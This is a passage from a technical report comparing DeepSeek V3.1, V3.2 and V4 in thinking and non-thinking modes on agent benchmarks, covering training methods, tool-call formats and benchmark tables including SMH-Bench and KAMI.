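| SWE-bench Multilingual | 29.3 | 54.5 | 30.5 | – |
| Terminal-bench | 13.3 | 31.3 | 5.7 | – |
| **Search agents** | | | | |
| BrowseComp | – | – | 8.9 | 30.0 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese version | – | – | 35.7 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | – | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with Python and search | – | – | 24.8 | 29.8 |
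| **No agent** | | | | |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | – | 17.7 | 15.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.0 | 56.4 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 55.1 | 68.4 | 71.6 | 76.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.4 | 66.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |

No agent test has a score for both modes of V3.1. The model scored 66.0 on SWE-bench Verified without thinking and 30.0 on BrowseComp with thinking, but the tasks, tools and scaffolds were different, so these scores don't show that V3.1 is a better agent without thinking.

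The blanks don't necessarily mean that V3.1 could not fix bugs in thinking mode or search the web in non-thinking mode. The non-thinking column also has a blank for Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Any chat model can attempt an exam question, so DeepSeek must have chosen not to run that test or not to publish the score. It may have done the same with the agent tests, or it may have left out modes that it did not support. DeepSeek was able to run a reasoning model on the code-agent tests, because it reports scores for R1-0528, which reasons before every answer.

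On coding benchmarks that don't use agents, V3.1 does better in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode, by 18.4 points on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench and by 7.9 on the code-editing tasks of Aider-Polyglot. Yet DeepSeek chose non-thinking mode for its code agents. The reason may be the extra computation, since an agent that takes dozens of steps would have to reason at each one. Thinking mode may also have scored worse as an agent. The model card gives no evidence for preferring one explanation over the other.

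### Agent training or mode?

The older V3-0324 scored 45.4 on SWE-bench Verified and V3.1 scored 66.0, both without reasoning, so a change of mode cannot account for the gain of 20.6 points.

The two older models' results support the same conclusion. R1-0528, which always reasons, and V3-0324, which never does, differ by only 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. With 500 tasks, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. R1-0528 leads by 1.2 points on SWE-bench Multilingual but trails on Terminal-bench, with 5.7 against 13.3. The kind of reasoning R1 learned evidently gave it no general advantage as a code agent.

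The gains from V3-0324 to V3.1 in non-thinking mode are also largest on agent tasks. Scores rose by 18.0 to 25.2 points on the three code-agent tests, 13.4 on LiveCodeBench and 6.9 on AIME 2024, and fell by 1.5 on AIME 2025. DeepSeek says it trained V3.1 specifically for agent tasks, which fits these figures better than a general improvement, since that would probably have raised scores more evenly.

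Thinking mode shows a similar pattern on search. On Humanity's Last Exam, V3.1 scores 1.8 points below R1-0528 without tools but 5.0 points above it with Python and search. Tools add 13.9 points to V3.1's score but only 7.1 to R1-0528's. The two models are almost level on SimpleQA, where one good search may settle a question, but V3.1 scores more than three times as high on BrowseComp, which usually requires many searches. DeepSeek may have trained V3.1 to keep searching for longer, but it doesn't report how many searches each model made per question, which could confirm this.

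These comparisons have several weaknesses:

- V3.1 had 840 billion more tokens of pre-training than V3, much of it on long documents, which could help in a long agent run whatever the post-training.
- DeepSeek ran SWE-bench in its own internal scaffold. If it had tuned this software to V3.1's tool-call format, the older models were at a disadvantage.
- R1-0528's search scores come from a predefined workflow, while V3.1 ran in DeepSeek's search framework. Part of V3.1's lead may therefore belong to the software.

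The internal scaffold is the least worrying of these for the code-agent result, because V3.1 also leads by a wide margin on Terminal-bench, where DeepSeek used a named framework, Terminus 1. The card is fairly strong evidence that training made V3.1 a much better code agent than its predecessors, but it doesn't show whether turning thinking on would help or hurt.

### Sending tools to the thinking mode

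The API documents are stricter than the model card. DeepSeek's guide to deepseek-reasoner lists function calling, another name for tool calling, as "not supported". The guide is undated, but its contents fit the months when V3.1 was in service. It lists support for JSON output, which arrived with R1-0528 in May 2025, but not the tool use in thinking mode that DeepSeek introduced that December.

The missing feature is surprising because DeepSeek's previous reasoning model, R1-0528, had it. DeepSeek advertised function calling when it released that model, and the change log lists its scores on Tau-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations with tools, as 53.5 on airline tasks and 63.9 on retail tasks. With V3.1, the company stopped supporting reasoning combined with ordinary tool calls, at least for a time.

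The guide does not specify what the server did with a deepseek-reasoner request that contained tools. It could have returned an error, ignored the tools, or run the request in non-thinking mode. A proposed fix to LangChain, a popular library for building agents, is titled *fix(deepseek): deepseek-reasoner model cannot return `reasoning_content` with tools*, according to CodSpeed's performance report on the change. Developers would see missing reasoning if the server switched such requests to non-thinking mode, but a fault in LangChain could look the same, so the title is only weak evidence that the server switched modes.

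Anyone who measured tool-call rates through the API that autumn needed to check whether each response contained reasoning. If the server did switch modes, an experiment comparing deepseek-chat with deepseek-reasoner would have tested non-thinking mode twice and found no difference.

The guide describes other restrictions that made a fair comparison harder. The server accepted a temperature setting for deepseek-reasoner but ignored it, so an experimenter could not set the same temperature in both modes. The output limit, 32,000 tokens by default, included the reasoning. Requesting token probabilities produced an error. Sending earlier reasoning back to the server also produced an error, so a developer could not restore it through its proper field, even if the agent needed it.

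The open weights avoid most of these restrictions. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3.1*, a guide to serving the model, lists separate settings for the mode and for tool calling, and mentions no conflict between them. The mode setting is called "thinking" for V3.1 but "enable_thinking" for Qwen3. Template software usually ignores names it does not recognise, so a script written for Qwen3 could run V3.1 in the same mode throughout without producing an error.

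Users soon tried to combine thinking and tools. Thread titles on Hugging Face include a question about tool calls in reasoning mode and a complaint that tool calls over several turns were unstable. In *DeepSeek-V3.1*, a post on the forum of the hosting company SambaNova, Seth shared a script that used a modified system prompt to combine thinking with tool calls, but noted that the model did not explicitly support this. The post gives no success rates. Another user replied that V3.1, running on SambaNova without thinking, wrote its tool calls as JSON between XML-style tags. This differs from the format on DeepSeek's model card, so the model could also call tools in an unsupported format.

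### What Terminus changed

DeepSeek (2025) released an update, V3.1-Terminus, on 22 September to reduce the mixing of Chinese and English, remove stray characters from the output, and improve the code and search agents. On the new model card, DeepSeek says it changed the search agent's template and set of tools, and refers developers to the original V3.1 card for every other template. General tool calls and code agents therefore stayed in non-thinking mode.

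| Test | V3.1 | Change | V3.1-Terminus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-bench | 31.3 | +5.4 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 54.5 | +3.3 | 57.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 66.0 | +2.4 | 68.4 |
| BrowseComp | 30.0 | +8.5 | 38.5 |
| SimpleQA | 93.4 | +3.4 | 96.8 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese version | 49.2 | −4.2 | 45.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the model fixed 12 more of the 500 bugs. That gain could be chance, although all three code-agent scores rose. Some of the improvement may have come from removing the stray characters, because a single one can break a line of code or a tool call.

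The search results are harder to interpret, because DeepSeek changed the weights, the template and the tools together. The score rose by 8.5 points on BrowseComp and fell by 4.2 points on the Chinese version. Perhaps the new tools suited English-language websites better, or training the model to mix its languages less also made it less likely to search in both. Running the old weights with the new tools would help separate these explanations, but the card has no such test.

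The Terminus results also lack a code-agent score in thinking mode and a search score in non-thinking mode. Thinking mode gained general tool calls only in December with V3.2, which DeepSeek (2025) called its first model "to integrate thinking directly into tool-use".

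## How DeepSeek joined reasoning and tool use in V3.2 and V4

According to DeepSeek's release note, V3.2 supports tool use in both thinking and non-thinking modes. V4, its April 2026 successor, has a single tool format for both. The same tools are available in either mode, but DeepSeek trained the modes on different examples and, in V4, with different rewards. Either difference could make the model act differently in each mode.

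### Specialists for each domain

DeepSeek started V3.2 from the base version of V3.1-Terminus and trained it further with a form of attention that needs less compute to process long texts. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how post-training then began with a set of specialist models. DeepSeek fine-tuned each one from the same V3.2 base for a single domain and gave it a large amount of RL. Besides writing and general question answering, the domains were mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search.

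All six domains supported both modes. One set of models generated long reasoning to train thinking mode, and different models generated direct responses to train non-thinking mode. DeepSeek then trained the final model on examples from the finished specialists. After this distillation, it performed only slightly below the specialists, and further RL closed the gap.

Using different models to generate the training examples for each mode makes the modes harder to compare. Suppose the model that produced the thinking examples ran a program's tests after every edit, while the one that produced the non-thinking examples ran them once at the end. The final model would learn to associate each habit with that mode's think tag. It would then make more tool calls in thinking mode even if the reasoning had no effect on its decisions. DeepSeek does not say how the source models differed, so the size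 of this effect is unknown.

In the last stage, which DeepSeek calls mixed RL, it trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, because a model trained on them one after another tends to forget the earlier ones. This stage ran for thousands of steps and used GRPO, an algorithm Qwen3's developers also used. On reasoning and agent tasks, the reward depended on the outcome, the length of the output and whether the model kept to one language. On general tasks, another model graded the answer against criteria written for that prompt.

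### A prompt that combined two kinds of data

The model had to do some reasoning with tools before RL could improve it. DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, so it wrote a system prompt asking for both at once and relied on the model's ability to follow instructions. DeepSeek calls this a cold start.

The appendix of *DeepSeek-V3.2* illustrates this with one programming problem, swapping every two adjacent nodes in a linked list, under three system prompts.

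| | Reasoning data | Tool data | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instruction | Reason inside think tags, then answer | Use a Python interpreter, in an exact call format | Use Python during the reasoning, inside the think tags |
| When to call the tool | No tool | No advice on timing | Early, and in preference to reasoning in words |
| Limit | None given | 120 seconds per execution | 20 executions |
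| When to stop | After the final answer | No advice | Once it has the answer, with no tool calls in the written solution |
| Expected response | Reasoning, then answer | Several tool calls, then answer | Alternating reasoning and tool calls, then answer |

The combined prompt joins the other two and adds instructions to keep reasoning succinct and "let the code do the heavy lifting". These additions concern how readily the model should act. If V3.2 uses Python early in thinking mode, the habit may therefore come from them rather than from the model's reasoning. They may also be specific to programming, since DeepSeek used different system prompts for different tasks and published only this example.

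DeepSeek reports that the resulting behaviour was not robust, but that the model could "occasionally" produce the kind of run it wanted. That is enough for GRPO, which gives attempt i in a group the advantage

A_i = R_i − mean(R)

where R_i is its reward. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from the outcome. As an invented example, take groups of 16 attempts, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a 2% chance that an attempt combines reasoning and tools successfully. About 28% of groups will contain at least one such attempt. If it is the only success, its advantage is 0.94 and that of each failure is −0.06, so training makes the combination more likely. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 600 would contain a success, and training would barely start.

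This fits DeepSeek's account, in which a prompt elicited a combination that was rare or absent in the training data and RL then made it reliable. DeepSeek does not publish how often the combination worked before and after RL, so the main evidence for the account is the finished model, which scored higher with thinking than without on all seven agent tests that DeepSeek ran in both modes. Still, the account weakens the explanation that V3.1 lacked support for general tools in thinking mode because reasoning and acting conflict, since a system prompt and more training were enough to combine them.

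### Practice at tasks that need tools

For agent RL, DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 tasks: 50,275 for search, 24,667 for fixing software, 5,908 for solving problems with a code interpreter and 4,417 for general agents. It selected most of them in ways that made a tool necessary or at least useful:

- For search, several agents attempted each generated question. DeepSeek kept it only if the reference answer was correct and all the agents' answers were wrong. It added ordinary user-style requests, but only those where search measurably helped.
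- For the code interpreter, it chose problems in maths, logic and data science that required running code.
- For general agents, it built tasks such as planning a trip under a budget, which the model could solve only by calling the tools provided.

Such tasks give a model plenty of practice at using tools but very little at recognising when it doesn't need them. The length penalty discourages needless calls because they make a run longer. The reasoning tasks in the same RL stage may also have taught the model to avoid such calls, but if those prompts contained no tool list, the model could have simply learned to call tools when the prompt offers them. In that case the tool list would be a stronger trigger than the think tag. Testing this would require giving the model a tool list with questions it can answer without tools, in both modes.

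To test agent training without the effects of long reasoning, DeepSeek took the fine-tuned V3.2 checkpoint and gave it RL in non-thinking mode, using only the synthetic general-agent tasks. Its scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. DeepSeek had earlier restricted RL to search and code environments for V3.2-Exp, an experimental predecessor, and this brought no improvement on those benchmarks. A model can therefore become a better agent without writing any reasoning, but the improvement depends heavily on the training tasks. DeepSeek does not report whether the gains also appeared with thinking turned on.

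### V4's specialists for each mode

According to its model card (DeepSeek, 2026), V4 came out on 24 April and has three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. Both sizes of the model, V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and V4-Flash (284 billion), have all three.

DeepSeek again trained a specialist for each domain, with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it also trained separate specialists for the different modes, each with its own length penalty and context window (the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once). Think Max had a longer window and a lighter penalty than Think High, but the report does not give the training values. In DeepSeek's later tests of knowledge and reasoning, the windows were 8,000 tokens for Non-think, 128,000 for Think High and 384,000 for Think Max.

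A length penalty can change how an agent acts as well as how long it reasons. Suppose the reward is 1 point for success, minus 0.01 points for every thousand tokens. A search that adds 2,000 tokens is then worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. If the penalty is 0.001 points per thousand tokens, that threshold falls to 0.2 percentage points. The context window has a similar effect. A run that outgrows it cannot continue, so a specialist with a small window is better off finishing early.

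These figures are invented. DeepSeek does not say whether its penalty counted tool calls and their results or only the model's reasoning. It also does not say whether the settings differed by mode on agent tasks or only on problems such as maths. If they differed on agent tasks, V4 may have learned to be more persistent in Think Max because training penalised extra steps less in that mode. A user would see the model work longer when it thinks more, but the extra reasoning would not necessarily be the cause.

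The template uses only two tag arrangements for the three modes. In Non-think, the prompt ends with a closing think tag, as in V3.1. In Think High and Think Max, the reply begins with an opening think tag, and Think Max also adds an instruction at the start of the prompt to reason as thoroughly as possible. An experiment comparing Non-think with Think High therefore changes only the tag, while one comparing Non-think with Think Max also changes the wording of the prompt.

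### Merging the specialists

To merge its specialists, DeepSeek replaced V3.2's mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation, the token-by-token correction that Qwen used for its smaller models. V4 had more than ten teachers. The quantity that training minimises is a weighted sum of the student's divergence from each of them:

L(θ) = Σ_i w_i · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Ei)

Here π_θ is the student's probability distribution, π_Ei is that of expert i, and w_i is the weight DeepSeek assigns to that expert. At a single position in the text, the divergence from an expert E is

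D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_E) = Σ_v π_θ(v) · log(π_θ(v) / π_E(v))

where v runs over every possible next token. This is called the reverse KL divergence because the student's probabilities do the weighting, where ordinary distillation uses the teacher's. The student pays heavily for writing something the expert would almost never write, but little for leaving out something the expert writes occasionally. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on another model trained this way, notes that the method concentrates the student on its teachers' high-confidence continuations. An occasional habit, such as asking the user a question before acting, could therefore fade in the merge.

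Many developers estimate the divergence between the student and the expert from the one token the student wrote. DeepSeek uses the full distribution over possible next tokens, which makes training more stable. The student also learns how likely the expert is to start a tool call at each point, as Qwen's smaller models may have done.

Taken literally, the weighted sum would blur the experts together. If every expert scored every prompt and the weights added up to one, the ideal student at each position would follow a weighted geometric mean of their distributions:

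π(v) ∝ Π_i π_Ei(v)^w_i

For two equally weighted experts that search 30% and 80% of the time on the same prompt, that gives a student that searches 57% of the time. But if each prompt has only one expert, matched to its domain and mode, the student can learn to search 30% of the time in one mode and 80% in the other.

DeepSeek probably used one teacher per prompt, or close to it. It says the student learns from the expert relevant to the task, and its software sorts training samples by teacher. The Solar team says explicitly that it sent each prompt to exactly one of twelve teachers. If DeepSeek did the same, V4's modes could preserve the habits of different specialists almost intact, and the tag would determine which habits the model follows.

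DeepSeek says on-policy distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed RL or with averaging several models' weights. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) points out that mixed RL has to update one model on domains with different rewards and run lengths. This is particularly awkward if the modes need different length penalties.

An outside experiment in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) offers some support for the new method, although it compares on-policy distillation with fine-tuning on teachers' examples, not with mixed RL. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the teachers were specialists of the same size or larger. With same-size teachers, four merging methods each recovered between 96% and 98% of the specialists' performance on a group of agent tasks. On tasks outside the specialists' domains, the student lost 5.4 points with fine-tuning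 and 2.1 with on-policy distillation. With 8B teachers, fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the specialists' performance and on-policy distillation only 73.3%, but the student lost 14.8 points outside those domains with fine-tuning and 3.3 with on-policy distillation. If these results carry over to much larger models, on-policy distillation damages other skills less than fine-tuning does, but copies the teachers less faithfully when they are much stronger than the student.

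DeepSeek kept the approach for its next model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports using more than 40 teachers, some with architectures different from the student's, and an effort setting from 1 to 100.

### The same tool list in both modes

When a developer supplies tools, V4's template adds a block of text that describes them and gives the format for calling them. The format opens with a special token and resembles XML, a markup language that encloses each item in named tags. DeepSeek found that this format reduced errors in tool calls, including those caused by a character inside an argument breaking the surrounding syntax.

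The block includes a rule for each mode. In thinking mode, the model must write its complete reasoning inside the think tags "BEFORE any tool calls or final response". Otherwise, it must start its tool call or answer directly after the closing tag. The prompt contains both rules in either mode, and the last token determines which one applies.

This allows a fair test that V3.1 did not support, in which both modes get the same task and tool list and only the last token changes. Comparing whole runs from the first turn is safest, because V4 keeps old reasoning in conversations with tools, so the two contexts soon diverge.

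The thinking rule governs the order of reasoning and action. It sets no minimum or maximum number of tool calls, but it could still affect how many the model makes. V3.2's combined prompt encouraged the model to run code early and rely on the results, whereas V4 has to finish a block of reasoning before each call. While reasoning, it might answer the question from memory without searching, or notice three gaps and search for all of them. Finding out which happens more often would require counting the calls.

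### Other triggers for a search

V4 can also decide, before it starts answering, whether to search. DeepSeek trained it to respond to several special tokens, called Quick Instructions, that trigger small chatbot tasks. One of them, the action token, makes the model judge whether a prompt requires a web search or can be answered directly. The software places this token after the assistant-turn marker and a think tag. According to DeepSeek's guide to the prompt format, the model then gives a short output such as "Search" or "Answer". Other tokens make it write search queries, judge how authoritative the sources need to be, or decide whether to read a web page linked in the prompt.

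Chatbots often leave these jobs to a separate small model, which has to process the whole conversation again. V4 can reuse the work it has already done on the prompt, so the decision is quick and takes little extra compute. Researchers running the open weights can also measure the probability of "Search" for a thousand questions, then give the model a search tool and count how often it calls the tool for the same questions in each mode. If the results disagreed, V4's tendency to search would depend on which tokens it was given. DeepSeek does not report such a test, or how accurate the token's decisions are.

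Message roles may also trigger agentic behaviour. According to NVIDIA's page for V3.2, the model's template added a "developer" role exclusively for search agents. V4 keeps the role for DeepSeek's internal search agent, and the official API rejects messages that use it. A researcher with the open weights, unlike an API customer, can send the same request under the user and developer roles. Any difference in searching would come from the role, not the think tag.

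### Search in DeepSeek's chatbot

On DeepSeek's website and in its app, the mode changes how search works. In non-think mode, the product uses retrieval-augmented search, in which the software finds material and puts it in the prompt for the model to answer from. In thinking mode, it uses agentic search, in which the model itself calls search and page-reading tools and can do so repeatedly.

DeepSeek compared V4-Pro's answers from the two procedures on 869 questions.

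| Questions | Number | Agentic search better | Retrieval-augmented better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, objective | 196 | 56.1% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Easy, subjective | 321 | 61.7% | 17.4% | 20.9% |
| Hard, objective | 168 | 60.7% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Hard, subjective | 184 | 68.5% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All | 869 | 61.7% | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Agentic search won in every category, by a larger margin on hard questions. It averaged 16.2 tool calls per question but needed only modestly more computation, with 31% more input tokens (13,649 against 10,453) and 17% more output tokens (1,526 against 1,308).

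Most of the sixteen calls ran in parallel, so the model was less persistent than the total may suggest. A model that sends eight searches at once, reads the results and sends eight more has made only two rounds of calls. The small increase in output also makes it unlikely that very long reasoning explains the better answers, if DeepSeek's count includes the reasoning. The model wrote an average of 94 tokens per call, including the final answer. DeepSeek says it tuned agentic search to be as accurate as possible within a fixed thinking budget, so the chatbot may think much less than the same model does through the API.

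The comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from thinking, because the product changes the mode and the search procedure together. Separating their effects would require testing each mode with each search procedure, and the product provides only two of those four combinations.

| | Retrieval-augmented search | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| Non-think | In the product | Not reported |
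| Thinking | Not reported | In the product |

Most of the thinking product's benefit would come from letting the model search repeatedly if Non-think with agentic search did nearly as well, or from reasoning about the material if thinking with retrieval-augmented search did. DeepSeek's published benchmark results don't show which is the case, because they include no Non-think score for either search-agent test.

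DeepSeek also compared V4-Pro with the older V3.2 on 956 questions using retrieval-augmented search, presumably with the same procedure for both models. V4-Pro won 28.1% of the comparisons and lost 10.4%, a margin of 18 points. Agentic search beat retrieval-augmented search by 43 points when V4-Pro was used for both. The two margins are only roughly comparable because the questions differed, and the far higher share of ties in the comparison with V3.2 (61.5%) suggests that the judging may have differed too. Even so, changing the mode and search procedure seems to have made more difference to the answers than replacing V3.2 with V4-Pro.

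The number of searches a user sees depends heavily on the product. A model that receives search results in its prompt has no reason to call a search tool, however inclined it is to do so. If the chatbot uses the action token to decide whether to search, the weights may still influence that decision, but the product determines whether the model can search again after reading the first results. A user who notices that DeepSeek searches more with thinking on has therefore learned little about how the think tag affects V4 itself.

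When DeepSeek (2026) moved V4-Pro from preview to general release in August, it made the model available in the app through a setting called "Expert Mode". Someone comparing answers before and after changing that setting may therefore be comparing two models with different weights.

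## The same weights scored in both modes

DeepSeek did not publish scores for both modes of V3.1 on any agent benchmark. V3.2 accepts ordinary tools with thinking on or off, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports scores for both modes on seven agent benchmarks. Thinking improved the score on all seven, but by very different amounts.

### Seven agent tests for V3.2

Two of the tests use MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting models to outside software. Tool-Decathlon consists of long tasks that need many different tools, and τ²-bench simulates customer service.

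| Test | Scaffold | Non-thinking | Thinking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek's internal framework | 72.1 | 73.1 | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Not stated | 68.9 | 70.2 | 1.3 |
| τ²-bench | Standard function calls, with V3.2 also playing the customer | 77.2 | 80.3 | 3.1 |
| MCP-Universe | DeepSeek's internal environment | 38.6 | 45.9 | 7.3 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 37.1 | 46.4 | 9.3 |
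| Tool-Decathlon | Standard function calls | 25.6 | 35.2 | 9.6 |
| MCP-Mark | DeepSeek's internal environment | 26.5 | 38.0 | 11.5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two modes differ by five bugs out of 500. DeepSeek also tried other scaffolds, and all the results fell between 72 and 74, so thinking made no more difference than the choice of scaffold. DeepSeek describes non-thinking mode as only slightly worse overall. That is accurate for bug fixing, but it understates the gap on MCP-Mark, where thinking mode completed 43% more tasks.

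The Terminal Bench gap depends partly on the scaffold. V3.2 keeps its reasoning across tool results but discards it when a new user message arrives. Some scaffolds, including Terminus, send tool results as user messages, so in thinking mode the model would lose its reasoning after every step. DeepSeek recommends non-thinking mode for such scaffolds and used Claude Code to compare the modes. Non-thinking V3.2 scored slightly higher in Terminus (39.3) than in Claude Code. Using the better scaffold for each mode reduces the gap from 9.3 points to 7.1.

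Thinking mode might also have scored higher with a larger context window. DeepSeek noticed that V3.2 often checked its own work redundantly, and that its runs then exceeded the 128,000-token limit, particularly on MCP-Mark's GitHub and web-browser tasks. DeepSeek doesn't report how often non-thinking runs hit the same limit.

### V4-Pro on agent tasks and mathematics

*DeepSeek-V4* reports scores for V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, in all three of its modes. The table lists six agent tests alongside the HMMT mathematics contest and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that the model answers without tools. MCPAtlas is another test of tool use over MCP.

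| V4-Pro | Non-think | High | Max | Gain, Non-think to Max | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 63.5 | 43 |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 36.7 | 11 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Tool-Decathlon | 46.3 | 49.0 | 51.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
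| MCPAtlas | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 52.1 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

The average gain on the six agent tests is 5.9 points, less than a tenth of the gain on HMMT. A model that starts at 73.6 can gain at most 26.4 points, so the last column compares odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Thinking at full effort multiplies V4-Pro's odds of solving an HMMT problem by 43, but its odds of fixing a SWE-bench Verified bug by only 1.5. The limit on possible gains therefore does not fully explain the difference between maths and agent work.

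Most of the gain on HMMT comes from turning thinking on. Going from High to Max adds only 1.2 points on both HMMT and SWE-bench Verified, and lowers the MCPAtlas score by 0.6. On Terminal Bench, however, going from High to Max adds 4.6 points, slightly more than the 4.2 gained from Non-think to High.

The maths comparison is less fair than the agent comparison. On reasoning tasks, DeepSeek gave Non-think a context window of only 8,000 tokens, much smaller than in the thinking modes. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason step by step on maths problems, which it can do in its visible answer with thinking off, but a solution that needed 10,000 tokens would not fit. In Max mode, V4-Pro also got a special maths prompt that required a rigorous proof. The HMMT gap therefore reflects the mode, the window and, for Max, the prompt.

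In the same tests, the smaller model, V4-Flash, beat V4-Pro on HMMT without thinking, by 40.8 to 31.7, but lost to it in both thinking modes. This suggests that the Non-think maths scores depend on more than mathematical ability. Perhaps the two models wrote out different amounts of working, or one reached the output limit more often.

For code and search agents, by contrast, DeepSeek describes a single setup with up to 500 steps and a context window of 512,000 tokens. Those scores come closer to isolating the effect of the mode, although DeepSeek also trained V4's modes differently.

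The small window is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, because Qwen3-32B also gained far more from thinking on competition maths than on function calls.

### Why thinking might matter less to an agent

One possible reason is that an agent gets new information as it acts. A model solving a contest problem without tools gets none after the prompt, so it can only make progress by writing out more reasoning. An agent fixing a bug can run the failing test, read the error, change a line and run the test again. If the change is wrong, the next error message may reveal the mistake, so the agent has less need to foresee it.

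V4-Pro's results on CorpusQA fit this explanation. The test consists of questions about document collections of up to a million tokens, all supplied in the prompt, so the model has plenty of information but no further steps in which to work through it. Thinking at full effort raised the score from 35.6 to 62.0, a far larger gain than on any of the six agent tests.

A second possibility is that a non-thinking agent does much of its reasoning in its ordinary output. Over dozens of steps it writes commands, scripts and short comments, which all stay in its context. A script that prints an intermediate result partly replaces a paragraph of reasoning. The agent may therefore do far more computation than the same model does when it answers an exam question directly.

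Training could also produce the pattern. DeepSeek showed with V3.2 that agent training works in non-thinking mode, so training in that mode may have included plenty of tool use. If the Non-think specialists for V4 were trained with a strict length penalty, the penalty would also have discouraged long worked solutions in maths.

These explanations are compatible, and DeepSeek's scores can't separate them because the maths problems are different from the agent tasks. A better test would give the same model the same tasks with and without tools, and turn thinking off in each case.

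### The same smart-home tasks with and without tools

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, includes almost exactly this test. It contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. In the direct setting, the model reads a full description of the home and answers once. In the interactive setting, it starts with only a list of rooms and devices and must use tools to look up the devices' states and control them. *SMH-Bench* tests V3.2 in both settings, with and without thinking. Pooling its results over all home sizes gives these success rates.

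| Category (number of tasks) | With tools: thinking | With tools: non-thinking | Drop | Direct: thinking | Direct: non-thinking | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands (150) | 87.3 | 80.7 | 6.7 | 79.3 | 61.3 | 18.0 |
| Commands for several devices (250) | 52.8 | 48.4 | 4.4 | 60.8 | 40.8 | 20.0 |
| Ambiguous requests (150) | 85.3 | 79.3 | 6.0 | 65.3 | 56.0 | 9.3 |
| Automated scheduling (150) | 64.0 | 60.7 | 3.3 | 52.0 | 39.3 | 12.7 |
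| Conversations over several turns (200) | 85.0 | 76.0 | 9.0 | 80.0 | 60.5 | 19.5 |
| Remembered preferences (100) | 74.0 | 59.0 | 15.0 | 68.0 | 37.0 | 31.0 |
| Questions about the home (100) | 94.0 | 82.0 | 12.0 | 89.0 | 68.0 | 21.0 |
| All (1,100) | 75.0 | 67.7 | 7.3 | 69.5 | 51.2 | 18.3 |

Turning thinking off lowered the score by 18.3 points without tools and by 7.3 points with them. This is the best evidence in this report that interacting with tools can replace some reasoning, since the weights and the tasks are the same in both settings.

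New information can't be the only reason, though. The user's remembered preferences are in the prompt in both settings, yet access to tools still halved the drop in score from turning thinking off in that category. Feedback may explain some of this. The simulator rejects invalid commands, which the agent can then correct, whereas in the direct setting it can't revise its answer. In the paper's error analysis, wrong argument names made up 18.2% of V3.2's errors in the direct setting but do not appear as an error type in the interactive one.

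The difference between the tool and direct settings grows with home size. With tools, turning thinking off lowered scores by 11.6 points in simple homes, 4.2 in medium ones and 0.9 in complex ones. In the direct setting, the drop grew from 15.5 to 20.6 to 21.8 points. To answer directly about a complex home, the model must pick out the right devices from a very long description, and a query tool can do much of that selection.

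But a limit on tool calls may also have reduced the benefit of thinking in the complex homes, since an agent that runs out of calls can't benefit much from better reasoning. In one published failure, the agent used up a budget of ten calls after adjusting a single light. A worked example of a success takes thirteen calls, so the limit may not have been the same for every task. Excessive tool calls accounted for 28.7% of V3.2's errors with tools, and for none in the three other models whose errors the researchers analysed. On commands for several devices in complex homes, V3.2 completed 7 of 50 tasks with tools and thinking, 8 with tools but no thinking, and 16 with thinking but no tools.

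Non-thinking mode did not outscore thinking mode in any category as a whole. The only combination of category and home size where it scored higher both with and without tools was automated scheduling in complex homes, where the model has to set up rules such as turning on the stair lights when a sensor detects someone. With tools, non-thinking mode completed 15 of 30 tasks and thinking mode completed 12. Without tools, they completed 9 and 8. Chance could easily explain differences this small.

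### The original Qwen3 models on office tasks

In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested the hybrid Qwen3 models on routine work with files, text, spreadsheets and databases. Roig works for Kamiwaza, which has a commercial interest in business agents. His benchmark, KAMI, has 19 task templates. Each run created 30 tasks from every template by filling in random values, and most models completed eight runs, or 4,560 tasks.

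| Original Qwen3 | Non-thinking | Thinking | Gain | Mean output tokens, non-thinking | Mean output tokens, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 37.8 | 50.5 | 12.7 | 905 | 12,995 |
| 8B | 49.1 | 62.5 | 13.4 | 632 | 6,663 |
| 14B | 58.7 | 69.1 | 10.4 | 449 | 4,930 |
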